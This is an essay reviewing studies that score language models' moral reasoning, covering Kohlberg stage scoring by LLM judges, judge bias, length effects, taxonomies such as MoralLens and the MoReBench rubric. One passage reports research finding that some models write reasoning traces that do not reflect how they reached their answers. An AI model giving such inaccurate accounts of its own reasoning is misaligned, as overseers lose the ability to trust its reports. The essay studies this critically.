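The DIT asks a model to rank ready-made considerations, so it cannot show which reasons the model would produce without a list. To find that out, researchers ask the model to write an answer to a dilemma and then score the answer by stage, as Kohlberg's scorers did with interviews. Human scorers need training and a lot of time, but an LLM judge can score an answer in a few seconds, which lets one study cover hundreds of answers.

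In *Reasoning or Rhetoric*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) scored text from 13 models by stage. They concluded that the models had learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it. They are probably right that the models use this language, but their evidence that the development is missing is much weaker.

### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

The models ranged from Ministral 8B, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to DeepSeek's largest models, with 671 billion. Each model answered six dilemmas, about Heinz, stolen food, a broken promise, truth-telling by a doctor, a lifeboat, and a runaway trolley that someone can divert so that it kills one person instead of five. The researchers posed each dilemma in three ways: asking directly for an answer, telling the model to reason step by step, and telling it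 to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers to each version, which should make 702 across all the models, though they report only "more than 600".

An LLM judge gave each answer a stage, a confidence rating and an explanation. The table compares the results with the percentages Kasat and colleagues give as typical of people.

| Stage | Models' answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
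| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Of the answers, 86 per cent were post-conventional, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Larger models tended to score higher, but size accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation, and all 13 models had average stages between 5.00 and 6.00. The average stage was 5.20 for direct questions, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the philosopher role, but the differences were not statistically significant. The average also varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 (stolen food) to 5.61 (the trolley).

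In some models, the justification often did not fit the choice, a mismatch that Kasat and colleagues call "moral decoupling". The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Their justifications were at Stage 5 or 6, but the researchers considered their chosen actions more typical of Stage 3 or 4.

### The argument for moral ventriloquism

They call the whole pattern "moral ventriloquism" and think it comes from alignment training. Raters tend to reward answers that mention human rights, universal principles and the avoidance of harm, so a model learns to use such language in response to any moral dilemma, whether or not the principles affect its decision.

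Kasat and colleagues separate this interpretation from their finding about the models' language. They accept that a study of answers alone can't prove that alignment training caused the pattern, and that doing so would require examining what happens inside the models. They also admit that their argument may be circular. Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what alignment training aims for, so models might score highly simply because the scoring system and the training reward the same things.

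Kasat and colleagues base their argument on the assumption that if a model really reasoned, its stage would vary with its size, the prompt and the dilemma, and the stages of its answers would resemble those of human adults. But a model that reasoned extremely well about every dilemma would also fail these tests, because it would score at the top however researchers worded the question and would not resemble the average adult. Kohlberg expected a person's stage to stay much the same across dilemmas, although in practice people vary more than that. Researchers therefore can't tell from high, stable scores whether a model is reasoning very well or imitating good reasoning.

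A mismatch between reasons and choices could make that distinction, because an excellent reasoner should not argue for one action and choose the other.

### Reasons that do not fit the choice

Kohlberg ignored the choice when he scored an answer, because people at the same stage can defend either action. These two invented answers both sound post-conventional, and both oppose the theft:

> If we were choosing rules for a society without knowing whether we would be the patient or the druggist, we would want a public rule for sharing scarce drugs, not a race to break in. Heinz should therefore demand such a rule rather than steal the drug.

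> Everyone's right to life comes before anyone's right to property. Heinz should leave the drug where it is, because it belongs to the druggist.

The first answer is coherent, even though it may not help Heinz's wife. Only answers that contradict themselves, as the second does, are evidence of ventriloquism.

The study may not have separated the two. Kasat and colleagues do not explain how they assigned actions to stages. In one chart, they sort choices into rule-breaking and rule-following, and treat rule-breaking as the principled choice for a model that reasons at Stage 5 or 6. By that standard, the first invented answer would count as a mismatch. So would the answer of a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy, if telling the truth is the rule. Nearly all the models followed the rule in the doctor's dilemma.

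Kasat and colleagues also report a strong overall association between reasoning and action (a Cramér's V of 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). This statistic measures how closely the two vary together, but not whether the reasoning supports the action. If every Stage 5 answer followed the rule and every Stage 6 answer broke it, the association would be perfect even if the reasons given didn't support those actions.

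A simpler test would be to remove the choice from each answer and ask readers to guess it from the justification. If they often guessed wrong for one model but rarely for another, the first model would have a real problem. Kasat and colleagues suggest a more ambitious test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding response conflicts with the logically correct action. Either test would provide better evidence than assigning a stage to the action.

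### What the judges may have rewarded

The judges (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3) had also been through alignment training. If such training leads models to write about dignity and universal rights, it may also lead them to score such writing highly. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a test without an LLM judge, because the judge would need "the very capability under test". A judge scoring stages would likewise need to be able to tell principled reasoning from an imitation of it.

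Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They did not check their scores against human annotations, and they recommend that future studies do so. They also defend their judges, but not very convincingly.

They argue that the three judges agreed, but the table offered as evidence gives only each judge's average stage (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), average confidence and standard deviation. Two judges who each put half the answers at Stage 5 and half at Stage 6 would have the same average even if they disagreed about every answer. The standard deviations, from 0.28 to 0.34, can't describe individual answers if the judges gave whole stages, because whole-number scores that average 5.42 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.49. The figures probably describe averages over many answers, which would not show disagreements about single ones.

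The researchers also argue that inflated scores could not explain why the models were so consistent across dilemmas, but a judge that gives a 5 or a 6 to anything fluent would make every model look consistent. Their argument would hold for a judge that added the same amount to every score.

Inflated stage scores could create the mismatch between reasons and choices. Suppose a model argues at Stage 4 for obeying the law, and the researchers assign that choice to Stage 4. If the judge scores the argument as Stage 5, a coherent answer is counted as decoupling. The researchers' final argument, that inflation should matter less because the mismatch lies within a single answer, does not rule this out.

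The judges were more confident about answers at Stages 5 and 6 (0.87) than about those at Stages 3 and 4 (0.71). Kasat and colleagues take this to mean that the scoring is most reliable for the stages the judges assign most often. But a judge biased toward post-conventional language would also be more confident about answers at Stages 5 and 6.

The scores were related to style. The models' stages correlated at 0.61 with semantic density, which is roughly how much meaning the wording carries. Models above a certain density received Stage 6 for more than 40 per cent of their answers, and models below it for less than 10 per cent. The judges may have been rewarding dense prose, or more complex reasoning may need denser prose. Thirteen models are too few to determine statistically which explanation is right. When Kasat and colleagues tried to predict the average stage from eight features at once,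 the result was not significant (p = 0.18).

An experiment could settle it more easily. Here are two invented arguments for the theft:

> If you didn't know whether you'd be the sick person or the shop owner, you'd want the rule that saves the sick person.

> The relational dignity of the marital bond generates an inviolable obligation, which every compassionate community must affirm.

The first argument is plainly worded but post-conventional. The second has grander wording but means that a good husband would do it and people would approve, which is Stage 3 reasoning. Researchers could mix arguments like these in with the models' answers, along with interviews that trained scorers have already scored, and see what stages the judges assign.

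### The trouble with Stage 6

Kohlberg's final manual has no criteria for Stage 6, yet the judges placed 31 per cent of the answers there. The researchers asked them to apply Kohlberg's framework in general, so the judges presumably relied on descriptions of Stage 6 like those in textbooks.

If we follow Kohlberg and count the Stage 6 answers as Stage 5, the 86 per cent stays the same, but the differences between models nearly disappear. In the breakdown by model, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout have any answers at Stage 4 (about 11 per cent each), and virtually all the rest are at Stage 5 or 6. Merging those two stages would give eleven models an average of about 5.00 and the other two about 4.89. The reported effect of size therefore comes almost entirely from how often models reached Stage 6, which Kohlberg came to think his own dilemmas could not separate from Stage 5.

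The evidence for that effect is also weaker than it looks. Kasat and colleagues treated 234 scores as separate observations, but 18 came from each model, so the study has the same problem as the repeated DIT runs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a model's size and its average stage was 0.52, with a p-value of about 0.07.

The breakdown by model also conflicts with the overall distribution. If two of the 13 models have 11 per cent of their answers at Stage 4, that stage accounts for less than 2 per cent of all answers, not the 10 per cent in the overall distribution, and about 98 per cent are at Stage 5 or 6. The overall percentages also imply an average stage of 5.12, while the mean of the 13 models' averages is 5.38. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two sets describe different answers. The share of post-conventional answers is very high in both.

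### People whom the judges never scored

The human percentages are round numbers, and they did not come from the same judges. Kasat and colleagues attribute the percentages to a 2018 study by Awad and colleagues and to the wider literature on moral development. The 2018 study, the Moral Machine experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. It recorded their choices but not their reasons, so it can't show how many adults reason at Stage 4.

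Kohlberg's scorers worked from conversations, in which people hesitate, change their minds and answer follow-up questions, whereas the models wrote finished prose. Their responses averaged 198 words for models specialised in coding and 387 for models trained to reason at length. An LLM judge might assign a high stage to a short essay on the trolley problem by any educated person.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking people to write answers to the same six dilemmas, mixing these with the models' answers, and having the same judges score them all without knowing who wrote what. If most people were still scored at Stage 4, the contrast in the table would be real.

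### Rigid or erratic?

Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model across the six dilemmas. They call this consistency "near-robotic" and argue that a system whose outputs are identical for different problems is not reasoning about the problems at all. But the statistic does not measure whether outputs are identical. It compares the differences between models with the variation left over. Here are two invented models:

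| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
| Model B | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |

The version of the correlation that Kasat and colleagues describe would be a perfect 1 here because Model B is always one stage above Model A, even though each model moves up two stages between the first dilemma and the last. If both models scored Stage 5 on every dilemma, the correlation would be undefined because there would be no differences to compare. A high value therefore means that the differences between models are stable, not that their answers are identical.

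The models' choices also depended heavily on the dilemma, even if their stage scores stayed high. Nearly all broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in the doctor dilemma.

Another of the study's statistics points the opposite way. Entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over the stages. It is 0 bits if every answer is at the same stage and 2.58 bits if the answers are spread evenly over all six. Kasat and colleagues report an average of 1.82 bits, which they interpret as unstable development. The overall distribution gives a lower figure:

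> Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p
>
> = (0.01 × 6.64) + (0.03 × 5.06) + (0.10 × 3.32) + (0.55 × 0.86) + (0.31 × 1.69) ≈ 1.55 bits

If every model contributed the same number of answers, the average entropy for individual models can't be higher than this pooled figure, because pooling adds the differences between models to the variation within each one. The breakdown by model gives an even lower limit. Two models have all their answers at one stage (0 bits), nine have answers at two (at most 1 bit), and two have answers at three (at most 1.58 bits), so the average can't exceed about 0.94 bits. The reported 1.82 bits is probably a mistake, and the study provides no good evidence that the models' stages were unstable.

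### Did alignment training cause it?

The most direct test of the ventriloquism hypothesis would be to score the same model before and after alignment training. The study includes no model trained only to predict text. Even the models in its "base" group were trained on human feedback.

Kasat and colleagues offer Qwen3-30B Coder as a partial substitute because they think its training included less moral feedback. They report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and had a lower average stage than comparable general models. The vocabulary fits their hypothesis, but in their table the coding model's average stage is 5.33, which is higher than the 5.00 for the similarly sized Qwen3-32B. They also found nearly the same distribution of stages in models with different kinds of alignment training.

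Alignment training is still a plausible cause of the post-conventional language, given what raters reward. But a model could also learn this language from the many philosophy texts that discuss these dilemmas, or produce it because the prompt resembles an exam question. Some developers publish their models from before alignment training, so researchers could test these explanations by comparing models before and after it.

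Kasat and colleagues also conclude from the prompts that post-conventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out", but none of their prompts asked for any other kind of reasoning. *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think* (2026) set models to reflect different moral stages and then tested them on MMLU, a general problem-solving benchmark. The assigned stage changed both the models' responses and their internal representations, and more advanced stages often went with better performance. If researchers can change a model's stage like this, its usual stage may be more like a default setting than a limit on what it can do.

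### Models in the role of a teacher

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, used human judges to score answers from 14 models. They told the models to play the role of a teacher and gave them 88 dilemmas on topics such as confidentiality, loyalty to colleagues and parents' demands. Nine experts, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, voted on whether each answer was preconventional (1), conventional (2) or post-conventional (3). The experts agreed well on individual answers, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

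Most models had high average levels, but some depended heavily on the language:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.74 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |
| Claude 3.7 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |

Five models scored almost a whole level higher in Chinese, and the other nine models' scores changed by at most 0.13. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models had absorbed cultural norms from their training data, especially models from Chinese developers. But seven of the nine that hardly changed also came from Chinese developers. It is particularly hard to see why culture would affect the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 but not the 32B version. A difference in how the researchers collected or rated the answers seems at least as likely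 an explanation. One model, Qwen3-235B without its reasoning mode, has exactly the same scores in both languages for all five kinds of dilemma, which looks like a copying error.

Jiang and colleagues also report that models built for reasoning scored significantly higher in English (p = 0.018). The same test gives a p-value of about 0.3 when applied to the 14 published overall scores. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-235B raised its English score from 2.68 to 2.81, equivalent to about 11 of the 88 answers moving up one level.

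DeepSeek-R1 is the most useful model for comparing the two studies. Its English answers were almost entirely conventional when it played a teacher, but its average stage was 5.33 in the study by Kasat and colleagues. The role, the dilemmas and the judges all differed, so we can't tell which of them mattered. But the model's stage depends too much on the test to be a fixed property of the model.

Human judges may not solve the problem of trained moral language either. The experts worked from one-line descriptions of the stages, and the example for Stage 5 was "We must make exceptions if fairness demands it." A teacher who lets a pupil retake an exam because she feels sorry for him also makes an exception, but her reason sounds like Stage 3. Raters who treated every exception as post-conventional could agree closely and still misscore answers like hers. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2024 study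 in which people preferred models' moral judgments to human ones and could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. People may therefore favor the same language that LLM judges score highly.

Another approach has models score themselves instead of using a separate judge. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which covered six models in its January 2025 version, asked the models to place their own decisions on Kohlberg's scale. It describes this as a test of self-description, not a developmental diagnosis, and warns that a model may give an idealised account of itself. A model can do this easily if it has learned from a summary of Kohlberg's theory which stage ranks highest.

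### A stage without a history

Researchers can treat a person's stage score as a level of development because they have followed other people through the stages for years. They have no comparable evidence for models.

Kasat and colleagues looked for something like a sequence by ordering their 13 models by size and comparing the stages of successive models. They found jumps and reversals, and took these as signs that no real development had occurred. But the models are separate systems, several of them from different companies, so the differences between them are not changes in one system over time.

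A better study would score copies of one model saved throughout its training. If the model's answers moved from Stage 2 to 3 to 4 to 5, there would be at least some basis for calling the change "development." If the answers were a mix of stages until alignment training began and then went straight to Stage 5, that would be much stronger evidence for the ventriloquism hypothesis.

The model's missing developmental history supports a narrower conclusion than Kasat and colleagues suggest. Without that history, there is no reason to interpret a stage score as a level of development. The model may still be able to reason, just as a calculator can give correct answers without having learned arithmetic in stages.

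For models, other evidence could partly replace the history used for people. Researchers could give models the sorting task that Boom and colleagues gave to students, or ask them to explain why "it's the law" is a poor defence of an unjust law. Researchers would need new arguments for this, since models may have been trained on Kohlberg's.

### When the explanation is not the cause

Even an excellent explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Kasat and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Both models can write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a reader might mistake the text for a record of that process.

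A model might favour the theft because most discussions of Heinz in its training data do, and then write about the right to life because such answers usually contain a reason. A researcher could look for hidden influences by adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as "Most people in this survey said he should not steal it." If the model changed its choice but explained the new one entirely by property rights, its explanation would have left out the remark's influence.

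People's explanations can be inaccurate too, as Rest and colleagues argued. But researchers have tested whether people's scores are related to what they do, so a score can be informative even if the explanation behind it is inaccurate. Nobody has yet tested, on a comparable scale, whether the stage scores of models' explanations are related to what the models do. Without such evidence, the stage describes the argument in the text, and we can't assume it describes how the model made its decision.

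### From a stage to moral agency

A moral agent is, roughly, someone who can act for moral reasons and whom others can fairly hold responsible. A high stage score does not show that an AI system is a moral agent. Stage is a poor guide to agency even among people, since a ten-year-old who breaks a promise for a reward may reason at Stage 2 and still be partly responsible.

To argue that a model is a moral agent, researchers would need evidence that the reasons it gives affect its choices. If a model answers that Heinz should steal the drug because it might save his wife's life, its answer should change when the prompt adds that the drug doesn't work. Its commitments should also stay the same when the wording or its assigned role changes, or it would be unclear which commitments are the model's own. Researchers would also have to observe what the model does when it can act, especially when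 a principle conflicts with finishing a task.

Saying that a model has moral competence is a weaker claim than saying it has agency, but researchers don't agree on how to test even for competence. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that the available tests define it in different ways and lead to different conclusions about what models can do. Agency raises a further philosophical disagreement about whether a responsible agent must be conscious, or must care what happens to itself and others, which no method of scoring explanations can settle.

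## Concept scoring of text written by AI systems

Scoring an AI system's text by concepts avoids the main difficulty of the stage studies, which is that a model has no developmental history, because a concept score does not need a theory of development. Readers can also check a concept score point by point, which gives them much more to examine than a bare "Stage 5" does. For example, if a scorer credits an answer with recognising a patient's right to refuse treatment, readers can look for the passage.

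Most research on models' ethics has scored their verdicts rather than their reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the views of online workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so a model that departs from the majority may not be wrong. A group's majority views may also be inconsistent. Suppose three members of a hospital committee agree to respect a patient's refusal of treatment only if she is both competent and well informed. One thinks she is both, one thinks she is only competent, and one thinks she is only well informed. A majority then believes she is competent and a majority believes she is well informed,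 but a majority would still overrule her. Scoring the considerations avoids having to treat the vote to overrule her as the right answer.

### Reasons before and after a choice

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, counted the kinds of reasons that models give. They wrote 640 short cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups, such as five criminals or one doctor. After reading about 100 responses, they drew up a list of 16 reasons, called MoralLens. Eight are consequentialist (about outcomes) and eight are deontological (about duties, rights or fairness). An LLM judge labelled each response with one or more of these reasons, starting with the most relevant.

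The score, called the CDGap, is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. The first reason in a response counts for 1 point, the second for ½ and the third for ⅓. Suppose a model writes, "Save the five, because that saves the most lives and every life is worth the same." If the judge lists the number of lives first, as a consequentialist reason, and equality second, as a deontological one, they get 1 point and ½ point. Their shares of the total are ⅔ and ⅓, so the CDGap is about +0.33.

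The researchers told the models either to reason and then choose, or to choose and then explain. These are the averages across all the models:

| | Reasoning before the choice | Explanation after it |
|---|---|---|
| CDGap | +0.052 | +0.230 |
| Share of reasons that are consequentialist | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| How far the model saved the larger group (1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Explanations after a choice were clearly more consequentialist. But Samway and colleagues overstate their finding that reasoning before a choice is mostly deontological, since the average was almost even and slightly consequentialist.

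The last row is surprising because the models saved more people when they talked less about outcomes. This may be partly because consequentialist reasons include more than the number of lives, such as saving the doctor because she will contribute more to society, even if five other people die.

The effect of the order is hard to isolate because the prompts also differed in wording. They asked for a "Scratchpad" before the choice but for "Reasoning" after it, because models asked for a scratchpad usually wrote it first, whichever order the prompt requested. The models also made different choices in the two conditions, and different choices may need different reasons. Researchers could use the word "Reasoning" in both conditions and compare only cases where a model chose the same group both times.

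Samway and colleagues used the same scores to compare four models before and after a stage of alignment training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Three became more deontological, by 0.05 to 0.15, and the fourth became more consequentialist, by 0.07. This comparison is closer to the test required for the ventriloquism hypothesis than anything in the study by Kasat and colleagues, but it falls short because the earlier versions had already learned from example answers.

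### Labels depend on the taxonomy

In the example about saving five people, the taxonomy classifies equality as a deontological reason. But utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, also hold that everyone's welfare counts equally. If we moved equality to the consequentialist list, the gap for that response would rise from +0.33 to +1. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong on either list. They also found that models that appealed more to equality tended to save the larger group more often, as we would expect if equality is a reason for counting every life.

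Before calling a model deontological, researchers should move the disputed reasons from one list to the other and check whether the conclusion still holds. Reporting the 16 reasons separately would avoid the need to assign them to lists.

Scoring with a longer list of theories gives different results. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used five: Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism (morality as principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and contractarianism (morality as rules that self-interested people would agree to). Three models answered about 1,200 questions each, in four steps, and an LLM scorer divided 100 points among the five theories at every step. Virtue ethics had the highest average score at three of the four steps for Llama-3.3-70B. MoralLens has no category for virtue ethics,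 so a judge using it would have to label such reasoning as something else.

The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and only 16 to 18 per cent of answers kept the same leading theory throughout. This is still more stable than chance. If the leading theory were random at each step, it would change 80 per cent of the time, and fewer than 1 per cent of answers would keep the same one throughout.

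The changes may also be slight. The leading theories averaged between 23.5 and 28.7 points at each step, where an even split would give each theory 20. A "switch" might therefore mean only that duty fell from 26 points to 24 while utilitarianism rose from 24 to 26.

Switching theories can be reasonable, as when a doctor considers her duty of confidentiality and then the danger to a third person. In a separate experiment, six models matched the reference answers 60.8 per cent of the time when they could mix theories and 53.4 per cent when they had to use only one. The second figure is an average over all five theories, including any that suited the case badly.

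The LLM scorer also judged whether each switch was justified, and the models averaged about 0.19 out of 1. Answers without switches automatically scored 1 and contributed 0.16 to 0.18 of that average, so the scorer must have accepted hardly any of the switches. Human annotators accepted 94 per cent of the switches they examined. Until someone explains this disagreement, we can't use the scorer's results to say whether the switches made sense.

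### Weighted criteria

A label shows what kind of reason a model gives, but not whether it is a good one. To assess quality, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 specialists in moral philosophy write criteria for the 1,000 cases in *MoReBench*. Each case has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. A criterion describes one thing that good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An LLM judge decides whether a model's text meets each criterion. The researchers tested models on half the cases and plan to keep the rest private so that developers cannot train on them.

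In one case, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has a last chance this season to collect medical data. A climber called Alex is showing mild confusion, an early sign of altitude sickness, and a rescue would be nearly impossible. Maya, the team's physiologist and a close friend of Alex, says she can monitor the symptoms. Here are two invented answers:

> A: We must consider the danger to Alex, whether someone who is confused can agree to the risk, whether Maya can be objective about a friend, the value of the research and the team's funding. All of these need careful balancing.

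> B: Turn back and take Alex down now. Alex could die up here and nobody could mount a rescue, whereas someone can collect the data another year.

The criteria below are also invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the danger to Alex | +3 | Met | Met |
| Asks whether a confused climber can agree to the risk | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Asks whether Maya can be objective | +1 | Met | Not met |
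| Explains why Alex's safety outweighs the data | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a definite course of action | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Dismisses the symptoms as too mild to matter | −3 | Avoided | Avoided |

An answer earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and every negative one it avoids:

> Score = 100 × weight earned ÷ total weight, ignoring minus signs

The total weight is 14. Answer A earns 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9 and scores 64, while Answer B earns 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 11 and scores 79. (This follows the researchers' description in words. Their printed formula, read literally, would reward an answer for meeting a negative criterion.)

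The main results come from the "thinking traces" of 14 models, the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer:

| Subject of the criteria | Share of all criteria | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Logical process (integrating the considerations) | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Clear process | 13.1% | 53.6% |
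| Harmless outcome | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The averages come from the published results for each model. Some figures in the paper's running text are lower, including 41.5 per cent for logical process.

Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in an article also called *MoReBench*, conclude that developers have taught models to follow safety rules but not to reason soundly. Comparing the two is unfair to the models' reasoning, because an answer can avoid harmful advice by giving no advice. With the benchmark's average mix of weights, a blank answer would score about 10 out of 100 just for avoiding the negative criteria. Part of the 81 per cent score for harmless outcomes may also be credit for what answers left out.

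### Long answers and lists

An answer can earn points just by listing considerations. Answer A reaches no decision, but it scores only 15 points less than an answer that reaches one. A model that named every consideration in the benchmark's criteria, avoided all harmful advice and did nothing else would score about 46, assuming the average weight is the same for all five subjects. By the same calculation, the 14 real models average about 53.

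A longer text has more room for such lists, and length appears to affect the scores. In all five model families that Chiu and colleagues compared, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one. They suggest that smaller models write out more of their steps and so meet more criteria. When they corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

The length correction multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters in its text. This penalises long answers too heavily. A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters drops to 20, while a model that scores 30 with 1,000 characters stays at 30. Since a blank answer earns about 10 points, a model that wrote 100 characters of irrelevant text for each case would get a corrected score of about 100.

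Setting a fixed length in advance, such as 200 words for every model, would be fairer. Researchers could also add irrelevant considerations to an answer they have already scored, then rescore it. If Answer A also mentioned freedom of the press and the welfare of farm animals, its score should fall, or at least not rise. In this benchmark it would probably stay the same. Fewer than 9 per cent of the criteria have negative weights, and these would lower the score only if they covered the irrelevant material.

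Answer length seems to matter less when a judge gives one overall mark for breadth. *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate seven models' answers to six new dilemmas on five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 100. Breadth is how many perspectives, interests and principles an answer considers, and depth is how thoroughly it explores the underlying principles and implications. The other three dimensions are analytic quality, consistency and decisiveness.

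| Model | Breadth | Depth | Average of all five | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 88 | 88.8 | 2,350 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86 | 87 | 88.0 | 2,200 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 82 | 84 | 85.4 | 1,900 |
| Gemini 2 | 80 | 83 | 82.8 | Not given |
| Perplexity | 80 | 79 | 80.0 | 2,100 |
| Mistral 7B | 78 | 76 | 77.0 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72 | 74 | 73.0 | 1,800 |

Mistral wrote the most words but ranked sixth, and Neuman and colleagues report that controlling for word count did not significantly change the rankings.

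The audit's five marks may all reflect one general impression of each answer, which would be a weakness even if GPT-4o did not favour its own answers. The models come in exactly the same order on depth, analytic quality, consistency and decisiveness, and in nearly the same order on breadth. Yet, as Neuman and colleagues note, we might expect an answer that considers many perspectives to be less decisive. Researchers could test this by deleting half the considerations from an answer and leaving the discussion of the others untouched. If the marks measure separate qualities, the mark for breadth should fall much more than the mark for depth.

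### Naming a consideration without using it

A concept score can also miss the difference between mentioning a concept and applying it. Samway and colleagues print a response in which a model chose to save two men rather than two boys because the men had probably contributed more to society and had "a longer life expectancy". The judge labelled this as an appeal to past contributions. The label is correct, but it does not show that the model was wrong about who has longer to live.

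In another example, a model had to choose between five men and five homeless people. It wrote that the group with higher social standing might be slightly preferable, but then chose the homeless people. One of the judge's labels was "Save the Underprivileged", which is nearly the opposite of the model's argument.

MoReBench is better designed for this purpose because it has separate criteria for identifying considerations and for integrating them. But scores on the two sets of criteria have a correlation of about 0.99 across the 14 models. Models that notice more may also reason better, or both scores may depend mainly on how much of a model's reasoning appears in the trace. The developers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini usually release only a generated summary of the trace, which may leave out reasoning that would have earned points.

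Changing one morally relevant fact, as in the test with the pharmacy case, would separate the two abilities better. If Alex had a blister instead of signs of altitude sickness, an answer should no longer include the question of whether Alex can agree to the risk. If Alex were confused but a rescue helicopter were waiting nearby, the danger would still matter, but the answer should describe pressing on as less reckless than before. A scorer could mark the two versions together and give credit only if the reasoning changes in the right place.

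### When the prompt supplies the considerations

A model can identify a consideration by repeating it from the question. For example, the description of the Himalayan case includes a sentence saying that pushing on would risk Alex's health and possibly the whole group's safety, while turning back would mean losing the research opportunity. A model could meet many of the criteria for "identifying" by paraphrasing that sentence.

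In an example that Chiu and colleagues offer as a success, an AI chess tutor has to decide whether to give its students fewer suggestions. GPT-5-mini gets credit for noticing the coaches' worry that the tool may hinder critical thinking, but the prompt had already described this. The model does deserve credit for connecting that worry with the students' results in an upcoming tournament, which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to do.

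Instructions in a prompt can also introduce concepts into a model's answer. All three models that Huang and colleagues studied leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, where the prompt included the instruction to "evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives". The researchers concede that this wording may have encouraged the models to compare costs and benefits. Moving the instruction to the second step would show whether the utilitarian reasoning then appears there instead.

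Similarly, a model's profile depends partly on which cases the test uses. In the MoralLens study, reasoning before the choice had an average CDGap of +0.36 when the groups differed in age and −0.14 when they differed in gender. A choice between a child and an elderly person suggests counting the years each has left, while a choice between a man and a woman suggests equal treatment.

Snoswell and colleagues think prepackaged cases are the most serious weakness in the field. They argue that researchers do 99 per cent of the work for the model by selecting the facts that matter. They found only one paper, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021, that gave models a raw stream of information. Only three papers tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information before judging.

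Kilov and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, went part of the way towards testing models on unfiltered information. They compared six models with professional philosophers and people without special training. On ordinary vignettes, the models generally did better than the untrained people. When the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. High scores on vignettes without such details may therefore be weak evidence that a model can identify the relevant facts for itself.

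Even when a test case buries the relevant facts among other details, a researcher has still put them there. A more realistic version of the Himalayan case would give the model the expedition's full radio log, with weather reports, equipment checks and one exchange in which Alex twice gives the wrong name for the camp. The model would be asked to plan the next day's climb, with no mention of ethics. A second version of the log, in which Alex gets the name right, would test whether the model raises safety concerns about everyone.

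### Which considerations matter?

Scoring by criteria still requires deciding what is correct, but the decision is about the considerations instead of the verdict. Experts may disagree about those as well.

Chiu and colleagues took care not to favour a particular verdict. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of arguments scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant. So the criteria seem to allow either verdict, which is what critics of verdict scoring ask for.

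But those scores also mean that careful arguments by experts fell far short of meeting everything on other experts' lists. The arguments were only about 500 words long, so the scores alone don't show whether the writers lacked room for points they would have accepted or thought some of the points unimportant.

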